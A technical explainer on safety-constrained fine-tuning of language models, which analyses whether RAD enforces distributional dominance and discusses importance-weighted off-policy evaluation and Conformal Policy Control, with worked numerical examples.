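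Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on example answers to obtain the reference, then applied RAD and Safe RLHF with the same reward and cost models. They used κ = 10, β = 0.1 and three random seeds. Since the reference's average cost was about zero, they set Safe RLHF's average cost limit to −10 for comparison.

The researchers used the cost model from training to measure the share of safe responses to test prompts from BeaverTails, the dataset that supplied the preference labels. For an independent check, they had GPT-4o-mini choose the less harmful response in each pair, using adversarial prompts from HarmBench, which they hadn't used in training.

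| Method | Safe share, BeaverTails | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.55 | 11.5% / 20.4% / 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 0.93 | not applicable |
| RAD, equal weights | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

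Safe RLHF and all versions of RAD were much safer than the reference. With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF on either test. The versions that emphasized the upper tail had more safe responses, and on HarmBench the power and exponential versions' win rates exceeded their loss rates by about 8 to 10 percentage points. The CVaR version's lead there was smaller than the variation between seeds. The CVaR version also won fewer helpfulness comparisons against Safe RLHF, while the power, exponential and equal-weight versions were about as helpful.

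These results are good evidence for tail weighting, at least in a small model. They are much weaker evidence about dominance, because the safe share covers only one threshold and a HarmBench loss doesn't show how severe the worse response was.

### Whether RAD enforces dominance

RAD's constraint sets a minimum for the favorable gaps but doesn't limit the reverse gaps. Suppose a new policy's cost is 20 lower than the reference's in 99% of quantiles and 100 higher in the worst 1%. The favorable gaps add up to 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, which exceeds the minimum of 10, so the policy satisfies the constraint despite its much higher cost in the worst 1%.

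With equal weights, RAD's constraint is even weaker than Safe RLHF's. The reduction in average cost equals the favorable total minus the reverse total, so if the average cost falls by at least 10, the favorable total is also at least 10. Every policy that meets Safe RLHF's limit in this experiment therefore meets RAD's, but some policies meet RAD's limit even though their average cost rises.

The KL-regularized policies from the supplement example do exactly this, with cost equal to −V:

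| Policy | Falsehoods | Favorable gaps | Reverse gaps | Change in average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty alone, β = 1 | 1.9% | 0.268 | 0.179 | +0.090 |
| KL penalty alone, β = 0.5 | 21.6% | 0.295 | 2.179 | −1.883 |

The second policy is disastrous, but its favorable total is larger because it also gives many more excellent answers. With κ = 0.2, both policies already satisfy the constraint, so the exact solution to RAD's problem would be the plain tilt with λ = 0, no matter how many falsehoods it produced.

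Tail weights help, but the constraint can still hold while the risk measure it targets gets worse. With CVaR weights on the worst 10% of outcomes, the favorable total at β = 0.5 is zero, so any positive κ would rule that policy out. At β = 1 the total is 0.12, so the policy would meet a minimum of 0.1 even though the average V over its worst 10% of outcomes has fallen by 1.67.

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of a lower spectral risk holds "provided reverse violations vanish", or at least as long as the violations total less than κ. They say that reverse gaps typically approach zero near the end of training, but they don't report these gaps separately in the results or the appendices.

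They do report a "dominance difference", the favorable total minus the reverse total. Despite its name, this measures the change in average cost, or in a weighted risk measure if the gaps have weights. A positive value is compatible with large reverse gaps. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version scored +56.6 with its own weights but −12.5 with equal weights, so it had a less costly tail and a higher average cost. It therefore doesn't dominate Safe RLHF. Compared with the reference, both values were strongly positive, as dominance would require, but that isn't enough to establish it. (The paper uses an unnormalized scale, so these values aren't comparable with κ = 10.)

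A developer who wants dominance should limit the reverse gaps directly:

∫₀¹ max( Q(q) − Q0(q), 0 ) dq ≤ ε.

With ε = 0, this constraint is first-order dominance. The reference policy always satisfies it, so a developer who also wants improvement can keep RAD's minimum as a second constraint. With a small positive ε, a spectral risk measure whose weights never exceed w can still rise by at most w·ε. For CVaR over the worst 10%, the limit is 10ε.

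This constraint would still require measuring the tail finely enough. In the supplement example, doubling the falsehood rate from 0.1% to 0.2% creates a reverse gap of only 0.01, so ε must be below 0.01 to rule out the doubling. If an algorithm tracks quantiles at 100 evenly spaced levels from 0.5% to 99.5%, the doubling doesn't change any of them. The algorithm would need extra levels in the extreme tail, and enough graded responses to estimate the quantiles there, before the doubling could affect its multiplier.

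## Using closeness to the reference to test outcomes before deployment

A developer can usually test a new policy by running it and grading its answers. But for some answers, the developer can learn the outcome value only after people act on them, such as when a patient takes a recommended medicine. The reference policy has often already been in use, so the developer has a record of its answers and their results. The developer can use this record to estimate how the new policy would do if it is close enough to the reference.

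### Reweighting the reference's outcomes

Importance weighting counts each recorded answer according to how much likelier it is under the new policy. Let the weight be w(y) = π(y)/π0(y). For any function f of the answer,

E_π0[w·f] = Σ π0(y)·(π(y)/π0(y))·f(y) = Σ π(y)·f(y) = E_π[f].

The weighted average over the reference's answers is therefore correct in expectation, as long as π never gives an answer that π0 can't give. If f is 1 when V ≤ t and 0 otherwise, the average estimates P(V ≤ t) under π.

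In the supplement example at β = 1, the weights are 0.35 for an unhelpful answer, 0.94 for an ordinary one, 2.55 for an excellent one and 18.9 for a falsehood.

As in the proof of dominance on the proxy reward, dominance on V holds if the average weight among the reference's answers with V ≤ t is at most 1 at every threshold t. At β = 1, this average is 18.9 for V ≤ −10, 0.44 for V ≤ 0 and 0.83 for V ≤ 1.

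Weights can make a worse tail detectable with little data. Detecting a doubling in falsehoods by counting them took about 18,500 graded answers from each policy. If every falsehood has a weight of about 2, one recorded falsehood is enough to detect the doubling, and 2,995 reference answers have a 95% chance of including at least one. But real falsehoods differ in wording, and their weights can differ by orders of magnitude, so a developer would need many more recorded falsehoods.

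### How many recorded outcomes are enough

The estimate can be far off in any one sample. For an event A with probability q under π, its variance with n recorded answers is

( E_π[w·1(A)] − q² ) / n.

If no weight exceeds k, this is at most (kq − q²)/n. For a rare event, the developer may therefore need up to k times as many reference answers as answers from π itself.

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the accuracy of importance weighting to chi-squared divergence. A standard rule of thumb is that n weighted answers are worth about n/(1 + χ²) direct ones:

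| β | KL (nats) | χ² | Largest weight | Worth of 1,000 reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.087 | 4.5 | 920 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 18.9 | 606 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 47.4 | 216 | 21 |

The variance of the weights can overstate how many answers are needed, because very rare, very large weights can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that about exp(KL(π‖π0)) samples are necessary and sufficient when ln w stays close to its average under π. For a KL of 10 nats, that is about 22,000 recorded answers.

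Suppose an answer consists of 100 independent choices between two options. The reference picks each option half the time, and the new policy picks the first one 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the rule gives about 3,700 samples, while the estimate based on variance gives 2.8 million. The rule gives only a rough scale because ln w has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats here, which is a factor of about 50 in w.

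Estimates also tend to fail with fewer samples than the rule gives, and reaching that number doesn't guarantee precision. With exp(KL + t) samples, the theorem's error bound contains the term exp(−t/4), which falls to 0.1 only when the sample size is 10,000 times exp(KL). Chatterjee and Diaconis note that their bounds may not be tight, so a developer may need far fewer samples.

For rare events they give a separate rule, which replaces π with π restricted to the event. The required number of recorded answers is then about exp(KL_in)/p, where p is the event's probability under the reference and KL_in compares how the two policies choose among the responses that produce the event. Testing for falsehoods in the supplement example therefore takes about 1,000 recorded answers, however close the policies are. The general rule doesn't apply here because ln w is far from its average for the answer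 that matters most. At β = 1 it would suggest only one or two recorded answers.

A developer can't rely on the sample variance to reveal this problem. If the record contains no falsehoods, it also contains no large weights, and the estimate looks precise. The average weight, which should be 1, is a better warning. At β = 0.5, a record of 500 answers without a falsehood would have an average weight of about 0.78 ± 0.05, which shows that a fifth of the new policy's probability is on answers missing from the record. At β = 1, the average would be 0.98 ± 0.03, which looks normal. Some estimators divide by the total weight, which hides the shortfall.

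### Long tasks and guaranteed improvement on average

In a task with many steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so it can become extremely large or small. In the earlier example of ten sentences that the policy always phrases the same way, the weight is 10³⁰ for one wording and zero for all others. The reference has almost certainly never written that wording, so its record is useless even though the outcomes are unchanged.

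An older approach reweights one step at a time and limits divergence to bound the error from not reweighting the other steps. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, developed it for mixtures of an old policy and a new one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) extended it to other policies close to the old one in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*.

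Let V be the sum of the rewards in an episode, with a reward after t steps multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. An action's advantage is how much more discounted reward it yields on average than an action drawn from the reference in the same state, if the reference chooses every later action. The new policy's average V minus the reference's equals the discounted sum of the advantages of the new policy's actions, averaged over the episodes it produces.

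The developer has only the reference's episodes. They can still calculate a measured advantage L by keeping the states in those episodes and weighting each action by its own ratio, π(a|s)/π0(a|s). Suppose that no event's probability differs between the two action distributions by more than δ in any state, and that no advantage is larger than M in size. Then

E_π[V] − E_π0[V] ≥ L − 4Mγδ²/(1−γ)².

The penalty comes from using the wrong states. After t steps, the two policies have reached different states with probability at most tδ. In any state, the new policy's average advantage is at most 2δM in absolute value, because the reference's average advantage is zero. The error at step t is therefore at most 2·tδ·2δM, and summing the discounted errors gives the penalty. By Pinsker's inequality, δ² is at most half the largest KL divergence in any state.

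This guarantees mean improvement when L exceeds the penalty, which is possible only if the policy changes very little. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 39,600·M·δ² and L can't exceed 200·M·δ, so a policy can pass only if δ is below about 0.5%. A KL limit of 0.01 nats in each state allows δ to reach 7%, where the penalty is 14 times the largest possible L.

Practical algorithms therefore take larger steps than the theorem supports. The trust-region algorithm limits the average divergence over states instead of the largest one, and developers choose the limit by trial and error. PPO clips the ratios in its objective but doesn't strictly bound them. Both also estimate advantages from samples, and the inequality doesn't account for the errors in those estimates. They often improve the average outcome, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

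### Bounding every threshold at once

Outcome dominance requires a bound on the whole outcome distribution. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate it by

F̂(t) = (1/n)·Σ wᵢ·1(Vᵢ ≤ t),

using the recorded outcomes Vᵢ and their weights. To turn this into a confidence band, they choose several thresholds and calculate an interval for F at each one, with error probabilities that add up to, say, 5%. F never falls as t rises, so the lower limit at one threshold also holds at every higher one, and the upper limit holds at every lower one. With 95% confidence, the band contains the true F at every threshold at once. From the same band, a developer can read off bounds on the average, the quantiles and CVaR.

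The following table applies this to the supplement policy at β = 1, with 10,000 recorded answers and approximate intervals:

| Threshold | Reference, P(V ≤ t) | New policy, P(V ≤ t) | Margin from the reference's answers | Margin from the new policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.1% | 1.9% | ±1.4 points | ±0.3 points |
| 0 | 20.1% | 8.8% | ±1.5 points | ±0.7 points |
| 1 | 90.0% | 74.5% | ±1.6 points | ±1.0 points |

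The record is enough to show that the policy fails dominance at the lowest threshold, before anyone has acted on its answers. To establish dominance, the developer would also need a band for the reference, and the new policy's upper limit would have to be at or below the reference's lower limit at every threshold. As with direct tests, that can't happen at a threshold where the two policies are equally good. If V takes only a few values, estimating the average of (w − 1)·1(V ≤ t) directly is better, because errors that affect both policies then partly cancel.

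In *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) proved that the largest error in F̂ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for tasks with a single action. They also worked out how this error affects common risk measures. If V has a range of width R, an error of ε in F changes the average by at most Rε and the average of the worst 10% by at most 10Rε. With the range of 12 in the supplement example, an error of 1.6 percentage points could change the average by up to 0.19 and the worst-10% average by up to 1.9, so the same band is much less informative about the tail than about the average.

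Another of their estimators predicts outcomes with a model and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors, which reduces variance. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the approach to tasks with many steps. Chandak and colleagues note that the variance of their own estimator grows exponentially with the length of the task, and that this may be unavoidable when outcomes can depend on the whole history.

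### Conformal Policy Control

The methods above evaluate a policy that the developer has already chosen. If developers use the record to compare many candidates and pick the boldest one that looks safe, they will tend to pick one whose risk the record understates. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this selection in its guarantee. Its method finds how far the deployed policy can move from a safe reference π0 toward an optimized policy π.

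The deployed policy has probabilities

π_c(y) = min( π(y), c·π0(y) ) / ψ(c),

where ψ(c) is the sum of the minimums over all responses. (The paper writes β for the clipping level c.) A very small c gives the reference, and a very large one gives the optimized policy. Dividing by ψ(c) raises all the probabilities, so the deployed policy's density-ratio cap is c/ψ(c), not c.

Rejection sampling produces this policy without retraining. The system draws a response from the optimized policy, accepts it with probability min(1, c·π0(y)/π(y)), and draws again if it rejects it. The share it accepts is ψ(c). For c below 1, the system is more efficient if it draws from the reference and accepts with probability min(1, π(y)/(c·π0(y))).

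Take the supplement policy at β = 0.5 as the optimized policy:

| Clipping level c | Density-ratio cap | Share accepted | Excellent | Falsehood | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | not applicable | 10.0% | 0.10% | 0.889 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 49% | 20.4% | 0.20% | 1.15 |
| 3.93 | 5.0 | 79% | 50.0% | 0.50% | 1.43 |
| 20 | 24.9 | 80% | 49.2% | 2.5% | 1.20 |
| No clipping | 216 | 100% | 39.5% | 21.6% | −0.99 |

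Clipping turns a disastrous policy into one that is much better on average than the reference. At c = 3.93, the system accepts only 1.8% of the falsehoods that the optimized policy proposes, without needing to identify them as false.

To choose c, the developer sets a limit α on the average loss. In the first round, each recorded answer has weight wᵢ = π_c(yᵢ)/π0(yᵢ) and loss ℓᵢ between 0 and B. The algorithm starts at the smallest c and raises it for as long as

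( Σ wᵢ·ℓᵢ + w_max·B ) / ( Σ wᵢ + w_max ) ≤ α.

The extra term stands for the next response, which the method treats as having the highest possible weight and the worst possible loss. The search stops at the first failure, even if a higher c would pass.

If the loss is 1 for a falsehood and α is 0.5%, unlimited data would give c = 3.93. With 10,000 recorded answers and the expected ten falsehoods, the extra term would lower the density-ratio cap from 5.0 to about 4.5. With fewer than about 1,000 answers, this term would rule out a cap of 5 even if the record contained no falsehoods.

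The theorem bounds the average loss of the next response by

α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen c when one calibration example replaces another. With B = 1, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.24. The reference must already have an average loss of at most α, the loss must have a known upper limit, and each policy must give some probability to every response that the other can give. The situations in which the policy acts must also keep coming from the same distribution.

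The guarantee averages over possible calibration records as well as future responses, so one unlucky record can lead to a policy above the limit. It also assumes exact weights, which take too much computation after several rounds of improvement. The implementation instead treats all past policies as one mixture and estimates w_max from samples, and the theorem doesn't cover these approximations.

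Even with exact weights, the method certifies only an average loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for both unhelpful answers and falsehoods, and α is 21%, slightly above the reference's 20.1%. With unlimited data, the method would choose c = 190. Then 1.5% of answers would be unhelpful, 19.5% would be falsehoods, and average V would be −0.76.

Running the test at every threshold wouldn't make this policy dominate the reference either. The responses whose probability rose most always have a deployed ratio of c/ψ(c), which is above 1 unless the method returns the reference. If those responses are also the worst, as here, clipping can limit the violation but can't remove it. The developer would first have to train with a dominance constraint and then use clipping as a second safeguard.

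### How Conformal Policy Control performed

The experiment on medical answers tests a related method that filters claims instead of capping a policy. The dataset has 4,851 questions from four benchmarks. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled each claim by comparing it with a reference answer. The method removed claims with low confidence scores to limit the average share of false claims among the rest. Prinster and colleagues tried 20 limits between 0.5% and 10%, each with 25 random splits of the data. The average share of false claims stayed at or below every limit, and the method kept at least as many true claims as competing methods. The labels come from the same model that wrote the answers, so they may share some of its mistakes.

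The active-learning experiment did cap a policy. A learner chose which records to learn from in each of three datasets, which ranged from 1,503 to 33,005 records, and an artificial rule made unusual records likely to be infeasible. The learner started with 48 examples, about ten of them for calibration, and made ten further choices. With α = 0.2, the cap kept infeasible choices to the 20% target while prediction error fell, and in some cases the capped learner was more accurate in the end than the uncapped one. This accuracy benefit comes partly from the test's design, because infeasible records had noisier labels.

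The biomolecular experiment is the closest to language-model fine-tuning. A Pythia model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens, and a synthetic function that imitates the difficulties of protein design scored them. Prinster and colleagues improved the model over 20 rounds of DPO. Without a cap, more than 80% of its sequences became infeasible. The cap let them control this rate. When they limited the rate to a value above 60%, the capped model found slightly better sequences than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

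In a further test on a two-dimensional optimization problem, the capped method stayed well below a 40% limit at three exploration settings, while the standard method exceeded it at all three. These results suggest that the approximations work for common failures. None of the limits on policies was below 20%, so the experiments provide no evidence about harms that occur once in a thousand responses.

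### Harms missing from the record

If a harm never appears in the record, every weighted estimate of it is zero, whatever the new policy does. The only useful bound then comes from the density-ratio cap. After n recorded answers without the harm, the reference's rate is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence, so a policy with a cap of k has a rate of at most about 3k/n. With 3,000 answers and a cap of 5, that bound is about 0.5%.

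The developer has to apply this calculation to the deployed cap c/ψ(c), which can be far above c if the two policies have little in common. One remedy is to stop after the first rejection and take an answer from the reference instead. The density ratio then can't exceed c + 1 − ψ(c), and the system makes at most one extra draw. At c = 3.93, the cap would be 4.1 instead of 5.0.

A cap enforced separately for every prompt also applies in situations that the record doesn't cover. If a newly approved medicine makes some familiar advice dangerous, the new policy is still at most k times as likely as the reference to give that advice. But the developer doesn't know how often the reference would give it, and can find out only by testing the reference in the new situation.
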